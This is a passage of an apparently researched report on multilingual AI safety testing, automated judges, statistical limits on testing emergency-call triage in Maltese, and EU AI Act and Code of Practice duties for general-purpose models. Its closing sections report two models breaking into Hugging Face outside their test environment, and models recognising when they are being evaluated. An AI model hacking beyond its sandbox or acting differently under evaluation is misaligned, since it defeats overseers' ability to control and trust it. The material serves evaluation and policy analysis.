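A translated dataset can also be sound in one language and poor in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined a dataset whose Swahili translations comfortably passed its creators' own quality threshold, while the Hausa translations failed it. Since the Swahili translations passed, the gap is fixable, but a provider that reads only that a dataset "covers 12 languages" won't notice it.

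Even when a test is translated perfectly, some models write the language badly. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that evaluations often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure. In the MultiJail results for Llama 3 8B, the judge marked 129 Swahili answers unsafe, 88 safe and 94 invalid. The unsafe share is 41% if the total includes invalid answers and 59% if it excludes them. Either calculation is valid, so a provider could choose the result it preferred.

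### Automated judges

Grading thousands of answers by hand in 24 languages is expensive, so researchers usually use a model instead. Of the 42 studies with experiments in the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 26 used only automated evaluation and four used only human graders.

In the joint exercise, the automated judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of answers), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). They disagreed on 8.3% of answers in French and on no more than 5% in English, Malay, Cantonese and Kiswahili. The amount of text available in a language doesn't predict the disagreement rate well, since Kiswahili has less text than Japanese but had a lower rate. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then supplied the harmful information anyway, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient.

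When most answers are safe, a judge can have high raw agreement without detecting unsafe ones, just as software that never finds a melanoma can look accurate when melanomas are rare. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A judge that calls every answer safe scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this kind of inflated agreement among automated judges.

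| Source | Languages | Agreement with human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Vij and colleagues | French | 91.7% raw |
| Vij and colleagues | Japanese | 81.1% raw |
| *IndicSafeEval* (2026) | Hindi, Bengali, Marathi | kappa 0.84, 0.84, 0.81 |
| *IndicSafe* (2026) | South Asian languages, average | kappa 0.63 |
| *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) | Ten languages, average | over 92% raw |

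The two kappa results differ partly because the tasks differed. *IndicSafeEval* reports agreement on a choice between safe and unsafe, whereas the graders for *IndicSafe* also had labels for refusals and ambiguous answers. Judges do worse still when they rate general quality. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes very low agreement between judges and people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi on which of two chatbot answers was better. A judge that is good enough for one task in Bengali may therefore not be good enough for another.

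For most official EU languages, no such figure for harmful requests seems to exist. This matters more as models improve. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.6% of prompts in both English and Latvian, and the judge makes no mistakes in English but wrongly flags 5% of safe Latvian answers. The reported rate for Latvian would be 5.6%, the same as for the larger Llama model, so the whole gap could in principle be the judge's error. A judge that missed harmful Latvian answers could also hide a real gap.

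Human checks don't always solve this. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, human reviewers verified a 3% sample of the judge's labels by reading English machine translations of the answers. A translation that softens a threat or a slur would mislead the reviewers as well as the judge.

### How far does safety training carry over?

There is good evidence that a model that learns to refuse harmful requests in English often refuses them in Latvian too. Where it does, the lack of Latvian safety evaluations may not matter much.

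For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues began with versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost their safety training. The smaller one gave harmful answers to 59% of the test prompts on average. After they trained it on 2,889 English examples of refusals, that rate fell to 2.5% on average over 12 languages and to 6.2% in Latvian. Training it on Latvian examples instead worked no better for Latvian, where the rate was 8.1%, and left it at 35% in English.

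They nevertheless conclude that English-only training is insufficient, and the larger model's results support this. After the same English training, it still gave harmful answers to 20% of prompts in Slovenian and 14% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%, although it also used twelve times as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement. English-only training succeeded on the smaller model, but afterwards that model replied in the user's own language to far fewer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts, and a safe refusal in English is of little use to someone who reads only Slovak.

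The experiment may also exaggerate how well safety training transfers. The original models had some safety training in several languages, and relearning a behaviour may be easier than learning it for the first time.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models internally represent refusal in much the same way across languages with good safety training. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) extended this work to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that the pattern breaks down for languages that safety training has barely reached. It also found that models often separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, so a model may be able to refuse in a language but fail to recognise that it should. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also found safety mechanisms shared across languages, but training on well-resourced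 languages alone did consistently worse than adding data from the weaker ones.

On balance, English results are informative about other languages, more so for large models than for small ones. They are least informative for languages with little text and for local harms, which also have the fewest tests.

### From English to Dutch, and to Maltese

Dutch is a fairly easy language to extrapolate to from tested languages. It makes up about 1.8% of web text, slightly more than Polish, and is closely related to German and English. A model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests in the 12 RefusEU languages would probably not fail often in Dutch.

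Safety in Maltese is much harder to predict. Its share of web text is 0.0044%, a twentieth of Latvian's, which is so far outside the range RefusEU covers that extending the trend would be little better than guessing. Even Slovenian and Lithuanian, which have almost equal shares of web text, had very different results: the smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to 34% of prompts in one and 15% in the other. Arabic has plenty of safety tests, but their results can't be used with any confidence to predict safety in Maltese. Although Maltese descends from Arabic, it uses Latin letters and takes much of its vocabulary from Italian and Sicilian.

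English results alone support only weak conclusions about a model's safety in Maltese. A model that often gives harmful answers in English is unlikely to be safe in Maltese. Good English results make good Maltese results more likely, but they aren't enough to estimate how often the model will give harmful answers in Maltese, or to put an upper limit on that rate. An old Maltese result may not help either, because a model that once produced gibberish in Maltese may since have learned to write it fluently without a matching improvement in its safety training.

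Even an excellent refusal rate in Maltese would not measure other properties, such as whether the anger-detection software can tell an angry Maltese caller from a loud one, or whether a recruitment program marks people down for writing their CVs in Maltese.

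## What may a provider claim about a language it could not properly test?

The AI Act does not list the languages in which a provider must test a high-risk system. A provider's obligations to Maltese speakers depend on the system's intended purpose, where the provider sells it, and how people will foreseeably use it.

Consider a system that listens to waiting calls to 112, the EU's emergency number, and ranks them by urgency. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), such a system is high-risk under point 5(d) of Annex III even if a human call-taker makes the final decision. Its provider wants to sell it throughout the EU and may assess it alone, with or without standards. (Assume that it is not also a medical device, which might need a notified body.)

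### Where a duty to test comes from

The duty starts from the system's intended purpose. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, the definition of "intended purpose" covers the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation. If a provider promises "all EU languages" in a brochure, Maltese is therefore part of the intended purpose, even if the instructions do not list it.

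A provider can also commit to covering a language without naming it. Describing the purpose as ranking emergency calls in Malta covers everyone who dials 112 there, whatever they speak, while describing it as ranking emergency calls in English promises nothing about Maltese. For a system sold to Malta's emergency service, Article 10 supports the broader reading, because the data must reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting". Language is not on that list, but recordings without any Maltese would plainly not reflect an emergency line in Malta. The provider must also identify gaps in its data that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

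Under Article 42(1), a system trained and tested on data that reflects the setting where it will be used is presumed to comply with Article 10(4), which requires data sets to take account of that setting. This presumption does not depend on a standard. The article sets no minimum amount of data, so a provider with 50 calls in Maltese might invoke it, but it would gain little because the presumption does not cover accuracy or risk management.

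Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable use outside the intended purpose. Emergency centres expect callers who speak other languages. Members of the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) named language detection and interpretation among the most valuable uses of AI in its *AI special project final report*.

The provider must disclose the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires and, under Article 13, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect those figures. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A breakdown by language seems appropriate for any system that works on speech.

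The European Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on which languages to test. The nearest text is its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on which it consulted until 23 July 2026. That draft is not binding and covers only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for such systems.

### A manual in Maltese proves nothing about the system

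The Act's rules on high-risk systems mention language mostly in connection with paperwork. Under Article 21, an authority can demand the provider's documentation in an official EU language that the member state has chosen and the authority easily understands. The instructions must be comprehensible to the deployer, the Act's word for the organisation that uses the system. In Malta, where English is also an official language, a provider could probably meet both duties in English without testing the system on any calls in Maltese.

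The reverse mistake is to treat a well-translated manual as evidence that the system works in that language. A provider can get a flawless Maltese manual by hiring a competent translator, even if its system cannot recognise when a Maltese speaker is describing a heart attack.

### No failures in 1,000 calls, and none in 50

In this example, a failure is an urgent call that the system ranks too low. Only urgent calls can fail in this way, so the test uses only urgent calls. Suppose the provider finds no failures in 1,000 English calls and none in 50 Maltese calls. The observed failure rate is zero in both languages, but the Maltese evidence is much weaker.

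If the true failure rate is p, a single call passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent calls all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 0.3% with 1,000 calls and about 5.8% with 50. The Maltese result could therefore come from a system that ranks one urgent call in 17 too low.

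Only urgent calls count towards n. If the provider had tested 1,000 consecutive English calls but only 50 were urgent, it would know no more about failures in English than in Maltese. It also needs a separate test on routine calls, because a system that put every call at the top of the queue would pass the first test but be useless.

One of the formula's two assumptions is that the calls are independent. Ten calls about the same motorway crash are not ten independent tests. If the 50 Maltese calls came from only 25 incidents, with two callers each, the bound could be as high as 11.3%.

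The calls must also be representative of those the system will receive. Actors' voices would be a weak substitute, as they were for the anger-detection software, because a frightened caller may switch to English halfway through a sentence. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a developer who balances test data one characteristic at a time may still misjudge people who combine several. For example, a test set with the right share of Maltese speakers and the right share of older people could contain hardly any older Maltese speakers.

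The 1,000 English calls can tighten the Maltese bound only if the provider assumes that the system performs similarly in both languages, which is what the provider was trying to find out.

### How many calls would 24 languages take?

If the provider sets its limit at 1%, the same formula, solved for n, gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or just over 298, so the provider needs 299 calls without a failure in each language. For the EU's 24 official languages, that makes 7,176 calls.

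This is enough for a separate claim about each language but not for one claim about all of them. If the true rate were exactly 1% in every language, each test would have about a 5% chance of coming out clean, and the chance that at least one of the 24 did would be about 71%. To be 95% confident in all 24 statements at once, the provider can divide the 5% by 24, which raises the requirement to about 615 clean calls in each language, or 14,760 in total.

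Good systems will often fail a test this strict. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 calls without a failure only about 22% of the time. The provider can allow for one failure by testing 473 calls instead, but it has to decide this in advance. If it simply repeats the 299-call test until it gets a clean run, it will eventually pass even a system that exceeds the limit.

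Someone also has to judge whether the system ranked each call too low. If the judge catches only 70% of failures, 299 apparently clean calls show only that failures the judge would catch occur in less than 1% of calls. The bound on all failures is then 1% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. The provider could bring that bound back down to 1% with 427 apparently clean calls.

That correction works only if the provider knows that the judge notices 70% of failures. It could estimate this share by deliberately giving some urgent Maltese calls a low rank and counting how many the judge notices. If the judge noticed 14 of 20, the true share could be as low as 49%, and the bound on failures would rise to roughly 2%. If nobody has checked the judge, the provider cannot claim any bound, because a judge that approved every ranking would produce a clean result for any system.

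### What can the provider do instead?

A provider that can't collect 299 urgent Maltese calls still has several options:

| Option | Legal basis | Cost to Maltese speakers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude Maltese | Articles 3(12) and 13: intended purpose and stated limits | They get none of the benefit | People call in Maltese anyway and the system ranks them |
| Restrict what the system does in Maltese | Article 9(5): design and control measures | They get part of the benefit | Other calls move ahead of theirs |
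| Route Maltese calls to a person | Articles 9(5) and 14: control measures and human oversight | They may wait for a call-taker who speaks Maltese | The system mistakes Maltese for another language |
| Commission a test built by speakers | Articles 9(8), 10 and 42(1): testing and data | They wait longer for the system | There are too few real urgent calls |
| Release the system and monitor it | Articles 20, 72 and 73: correction, monitoring and incident reports | They suffer the harm that reveals the fault | Nobody notices the failures |

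Excluding the language is the cheapest option for the provider, but it may pass the problem to someone less able to solve it. If an emergency centre adapts the system to Maltese itself, and the change is a substantial modification, the centre becomes the provider under Article 25 and must carry out a new conformity assessment. The centre probably has more Maltese recordings than the original provider but much less experience of testing AI.

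A provider could let the system transcribe Maltese calls but not rank them. The European Commission would treat a tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords as outside point 5(d), but not one that checks calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency to help classify them. The restriction therefore takes Maltese out of the high-risk rules only if call-takers get the text without any indication of severity. Even then, a transcript that turned "he can't breathe" into something harmless could delay an ambulance, and no conformity assessment under the AI Act would have covered the transcription.

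Another restriction would let the system move a Maltese call up the queue but never down. Maltese calls would still lose places whenever the system moved an English call ahead of them.

A considerable advantage of routing is that the provider can test it without knowing how well the system ranks Maltese calls. It only needs to know how often the system fails to recognise the language. If the system recognises every call in a sample of 299 Maltese calls and passes them to a call-taker, the provider can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such calls. Even if the system ranked every missed call too low, the failure rate would stay below 1%. Most of the test can use routine calls, which makes recordings easier to find, but the sample must include distressed callers because panic may make a language harder to recognise.

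Routing works well in Italy, where few callers speak Maltese. In Malta, the system would pass most calls to a person and rank hardly any. A provider that wants to sell there needs a proper Maltese test, and it could most easily collect the calls for that test in Malta.

For such a test, Maltese-speaking dispatchers would choose recordings from the archives, use ambulance records to confirm which calls were urgent, and judge the system's rankings. If the archives yielded ten usable incidents a week, collecting 299 would take 30 weeks. Archived recordings are subject to data protection law, but using them is more practical than running the system silently alongside call-takers before launch. A silent run would probably count as testing in real-world conditions, which normally requires informed consent, and a caller having a stroke can't give it.

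Monitoring is necessary after any launch but can't replace testing, because Article 9(8) requires tests before the system goes on the market. Monitoring would also find the fault slowly, while putting urgent callers at risk. If the true failure rate were 5%, it would take 59 urgent Maltese calls to have a 95% chance of at least one failure, and by then the system would on average have ranked about three urgent callers too low. This assumes that someone notices each failure, but a family whose relative died before the ambulance came may never learn that software had put the call near the back of the queue.

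The monitoring rules do give the provider and the emergency centre firm duties once they know of a problem. The centre must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that does not conform, and must report serious incidents, which include deaths. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission has issued draft guidance on the reporting duty.

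The most defensible course is to route Maltese calls to a person, build the test in the meantime, and let the system rank Maltese calls only after it passes the test. This costs more than excluding Maltese, but it protects people who call in Maltese whatever the instructions contain.

### Is a disclaimer enough?

The provider may hope to avoid this work with a sentence in the instructions such as "not validated for Maltese". This approach has some legal support, because Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions and Article 9(3) limits the provider's duty to risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

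Article 9(5) requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then to control those it can't eliminate, and also to give deployers the necessary information. A disclaimer falls under the last requirement. If the system can recognise Maltese and pass the call to a person, a safer design is feasible, and a provider that relies on the disclaimer alone has not met the first requirement.

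A disclaimer also works only if its reader can act on it. An employer who reads that a recruitment program can't handle Maltese CVs can ask applicants to write in English. An emergency centre does not choose its callers' language, and the callers never see the instructions. The centre can follow the warning only if it can keep Maltese calls away from the system.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a provider can't escape the high-risk rules merely by asserting that it excludes high-risk uses if its examples and marketing promote them. Limits on use should be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". The same reasoning would apply to a firm that excludes Maltese in its instructions but shows the Maltese flag on its website, although the passage does not concern languages or accuracy.

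A disclaimer might be enough for a language that callers in the country rarely use and that the system can't reliably recognise. Even then, the provider could send every call in an unrecognised language to a person.

### Does leaving a language out discriminate?

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include language and membership of a national minority. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so whether it applies to an emergency service's choice of software is open to argument. The provider must consider the issue either way, because Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to assess risks to fundamental rights.

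The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers healthcare and services available to the public, but protects racial and ethnic origin, not language. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice named language among the features that can mark an ethnic group. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), it held that one such feature alone does not establish ethnic origin. A rule that disadvantages Hungarian speakers in Slovakia could still be indirect discrimination if it particularly affected people of Hungarian origin, unless it served a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

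Exclusion may or may not put callers at a disadvantage, depending on how their calls are handled. If a Hungarian-speaking call-taker answers at once, they lose nothing and may get better service than callers the system ranks. If their calls stay in the queue while the system moves urgent Slovak calls ahead, an urgent Hungarian caller may wait longer than before the centre bought the system. The provider could argue that ranking Hungarian calls without a test would be more dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of not ranking them, but it doesn't justify leaving them at the back of the queue.

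The emergency service has its own duty under Article 27, which requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, taking into account the information the provider has supplied. If the provider gives a single accuracy figure for all languages, the service can't tell that Hungarian speakers face a different risk.

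### Three statements for the technical file

The EU declaration of conformity is a poor place for these qualifications. Annex V requires a statement that the system conforms with the Act, and it does not provide for exceptions by language. The provider therefore has to set the limits in the intended purpose and support them in the technical documentation. It could defend the following statement, provided that it did what the statement describes:

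> Two Maltese-speaking dispatchers checked how version 3.2 ranked 50 urgent calls and found none ranked too low. The calls were chosen at random from the 2026 records of Malta's emergency service, with one call per incident. If the dispatchers missed no failures, the failure rate for such calls is below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. This does not show that the rate meets the provider's limit of 1%. The system therefore passes calls in Maltese to a call-taker without ranking them, and the provider does not offer it for use in Malta.

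An outsider could repeat this test and refute the statement if it is wrong, because the provider gives the version, the source of the calls, the judges, and the result with its uncertainty. The provider is also right not to use 50 clean calls to justify ranking Maltese. The file would still need a reason for the 1% limit and separate evidence that the system recognises Maltese.

A second provider might write:

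> Tests on 10,000 urgent calls without a single failure show that the system ranks emergency calls accurately in all 24 official EU languages.

This statement is too broad. Ten thousand clean calls give an upper bound of 0.03% for the mixture of languages in the test, but if only 50 of them were in Maltese, the bound for Maltese is 5.8%. Ten thousand is also fewer than the 14,760 calls needed to support a 1% limit in all 24 languages at once. The provider could correct the statement by reporting each language separately and claiming a rate below 1% only where it had at least 299 clean calls.

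The last example is typical of product descriptions:

> The system supports Maltese, although performance may vary.

The claim that the system "supports Maltese" is too vague to check. It would remain true if the system ranked half of all urgent Maltese calls too low, so no test could disprove it, and an emergency service could not use it to assess the risk to its callers. Nor does the claim protect the provider, because it makes Maltese part of the system's intended purpose. The provider must now show that the system is accurate enough in Maltese, and it has offered no evidence of that.

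## How are general-purpose models assessed for risks that have no accepted evaluation?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer medical questions or help rank emergency calls. It has no single intended purpose to assess it against, so the AI Act regulates it separately from the systems that firms build on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the agent. If the maker of the emergency-call system had used such a model, it would still have to assess its own system, and the model's supplier would have separate duties.

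The provider of a general-purpose model has continuing duties, which the AI Office supervises. The model gets no CE mark or certificate, and no notified body examines it. Article 53 requires most providers to document how they built and tested the model and to inform the firms that build on it. Article 55 adds heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the highly capable models that could cause harm at the scale of the Union. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

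### Standardised protocols without a standard

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. There is no harmonised standard for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, although the article's wording suggests that standardised protocols exist. The draft standards that Nannini and colleagues list are for high-risk systems.

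A "standardised" protocol here plausibly means one that several laboratories apply in the same way. It can't mean a "harmonised" one, because then nobody could comply. Annex XI of the Act supports this reading, because it lets providers describe evaluations based on public protocols or on other methods.

In July, NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes behind the ten-language exercise, issued a best-practice document that is one candidate for a shared protocol. It guides evaluators through choosing an evaluation, designing the protocol, writing the code, and running and debugging the test. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another model) grades the answers. A laboratory that followed it would probably run a manipulation test with fewer errors, but would still not know whether the test measured manipulation.

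### Three ways to show compliance

| Route | Available in December 2026? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | No | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers |
| Code of Practice | Yes, since July 2025 | The provider may rely on it, but gets no presumption |
| Alternative adequate means | Yes | The Commission assesses whether they are adequate |

Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code of Practice with input from companies, researchers and civil society. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance.

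This approval does not grant a presumption of conformity, because codes of practice "have limited legal effect" (Recital 41 of the 2026 amending regulation). The European Union used this as a reason to remove the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission only has to assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, monitor how well it works, and publish its view on whether it is adequate. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

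Signing the Code still helps a provider, because it can then point to a method that the European Commission has accepted in general, whereas a provider outside the Code must defend its whole approach. The Commission also promises signatories more trust. But a signatory could follow every measure in the Code and still breach Article 55 if its evaluation missed a serious risk.

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, so they must show compliance by other means for any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU. The Code may still influence them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the safety and security chapter could shape expectations worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator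 Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already measures eight developers against the chapter, half of which have not signed.

### Which risks must a signatory assess?

Samwald and colleagues name four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or more harmful;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
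- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health. It then decides which are systemic, using factors such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A provider may therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. It must describe to the AI Office how it searched for risks, but it does not have to evaluate the ones it ruled out.

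### What counts as a good evaluation?

Under the Code, evaluations of these risks need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is accurate within the test setting, which requires test questions that were not in the model's training data and large enough samples. It has external validity if the result indicates reasonably well how the model behaves outside that setting. It is reproducible if others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

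This comes closer to requiring a validated test than any of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Its weak point is external validity, which a provider may show by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, even if the difference is large.

The Code is also more demanding about the state of the art than product law, where the phrase means what specialists generally acknowledge. Samwald and colleagues instead define it as the "forefront" of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so a month-old paper on measuring manipulation could count. This pushes providers towards better methods, but other laboratories have had the least time to check the newest ones.

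Providers must also make a serious effort to draw out what the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor tools and too little time. The tester must at least match the effort of the people who might misuse the model. A model that succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. The 96% figure is more relevant if an attacker can retry freely, and the 10% figure if a single failure would alert the victim. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' practice with this part of the Code, looking at methods such as varying a model's computing time and allowing repeated attempts.

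Besides testing the model, the provider must gather information that does not depend on it, such as research literature, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. It must describe how the harm could come about and estimate how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". A provider can therefore assess a risk that nobody can yet measure, although two providers may mean different things by "moderate".

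### Setting the limit and the margin

For each of the four named risks, the provider must define tiers that are "measurable" and based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This exception does not cover harmful manipulation or loss of control, although measurement of both is disputed. For these, the provider will have to measure something it can count, such as the share of test subjects who change their minds, whether or not that measure tracks the danger.

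The Code requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 50 of 100 expert-level hacking tasks. In a first test the model completes 32, and with better tools and more time it completes 44. The 95% confidence interval for the second result runs from about 35% to 54%, so the model's true success rate may already exceed 50%. The provider would add the safeguards now if its margin were ten points but not if it were five, and it could claim to have followed the Code in either case.

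A signatory to the Code may release a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. It sets out its limits in its Safety and Security Framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before launch. It may already have the test results by then, so it could raise a limit after seeing an unfavourable result, although it would have to record the change and its reasons and give the AI Office the new version. Article 9 of the Act is stricter for high-risk systems, since it requires the thresholds to be set before the test.

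### Outside evaluators

Signatories must normally also have independent evaluators test for the systemic risks. These evaluators may need more than the public version of the model, such as a version without safety training, because refusals can hide the model's capabilities. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods.

There are two exceptions. The first applies if the provider looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Providers could often fail to find evaluators for a risk with no accepted evaluation, since few people will have experience measuring it.

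The second applies if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". The provider must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks of the relevant capabilities. The earlier model may qualify without having gone through the full assessment if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves work on small updates. It also means that a model can avoid outside testing because it resembles one that nobody assessed under the Code, and the benchmarks used to show the resemblance may not capture the risk.

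### Nothing on languages

The safety and security chapter has no provision on languages, so a provider could test for all four named risks only in English without breaking any express rule.

Two general rules nevertheless support testing in more languages. Evaluations must match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, which for a chatbot sold throughout the EU includes all 24 official languages. They must also match the effort that people would put into misusing it. Someone who wants help with an attack will try whichever language has the weakest safeguards, and safety training often works less well in languages with little text. Testing a model's refusals only in English is therefore hard to reconcile with the Code. English-only testing is less of a problem for hacking ability, because the model writes the same program code whatever language the request is in.

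### Cyber offence: tests that models outgrew

Cyber offence is one of the easier systemic risks to measure because testers can check whether an attack succeeded without relying on anyone's judgement. A tester can set up a computer with a known flaw, hide a secret file on it and see whether the model retrieves the file.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that the model solved close to 100% of the tasks it attempted in Cybench, a set of challenges from hacking competitions, when it had 30 attempts at each. In CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, it succeeded 66% of the time with one attempt. Anthropic inferred that the model had saturated its cyber tests, which could no longer track progress, and stronger models have appeared since.

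A saturated test still shows that the model can do at least what the challenges require. It doesn't show how much more the model can do, which is mainly what Article 55 is about. Competition challenges also leave out defenders who notice an intruder and respond. So although the tests have good internal validity, their external validity is uncertain even for this fairly measurable risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative, outside their test environment, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The incident shows that models can use hacking skills outside tests, though a single case can't show how often they do. It was also a failure of control, so the Code's separation of cyber offence from loss of control may not hold in practice.

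### Harmful manipulation: small effects on consenting strangers

To test a model for manipulation, researchers have to decide what distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion, and then measure its effect on people. There is no equivalent of the file that a model captures in a hacking test to prove it succeeded.

The most substantial attempt to assess a risk with no accepted evaluation is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind. They had 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India interact with a model about public policy, finance or health, and recorded changes in what the participants believed and did. The model could change both. The results differed by subject and country, so findings from these three countries, none of which is in the EU, may not apply there.

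They also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This is a serious problem for cheaper tests built on scripted questions, because a model that uses few manipulative phrases may still influence people strongly.

Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports a highest odds ratio of about 3.6 for changes in belief, compared with non-AI material. At that ratio, if 20% of people would change their minds after reading the non-AI material, 47% would do so with the model, and if 5% would, the figure with the model is 16%. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level at which its policy calls for a closer look.

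The figure is informative, since a model with no persuasive power would not have produced it. But concluding from it that the risk is acceptable depends on a threshold that Google chose. The Code covers the manipulation of whole populations and powerful people, perhaps over many conversations. No ethics committee would let researchers try to swing an election, so they test short exchanges with people who have agreed to take part. Nobody has shown how the results of these tests predict manipulation of the kind the Code covers.

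### Loss of control: asking the staff

Loss of control is even harder to assess because it has not happened on a large scale. Researchers test for parts of it by checking whether a model could act without supervision, evade monitoring or improve other models, and whether it tends to do these things when it has the chance.

Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research partly by surveying 16 of its employees. According to the system card, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating such work. The respondents use the model every day, so their opinion is probably worth more than another saturated benchmark. But there were only 16 of them, and they work for the company that wanted to release the model.

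Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to assess the model's tendencies. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be under evaluation. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo had received its first copy of the model less than two weeks before release, well short of the Code's 20 business days.

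Apollo's answer is worth imitating. Unlike a notified body, an evaluator under the Code can report that its test was inconclusive. The provider must then decide how to handle the uncertainty, and in this case it released the model.

| | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers observe | Whether an attack works | Changes in belief and behaviour | Abilities, tendencies and expert opinion |
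| Example from early 2026 | 66% on CyberGym | Odds ratio of up to about 3.6 | None of 16 staff expected a replacement researcher |
| Main doubt | Tests too easy; no active defenders | Short, consensual conversations | Models may recognise the test |

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one randomly chosen transcript of each kind, Gemini would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time.

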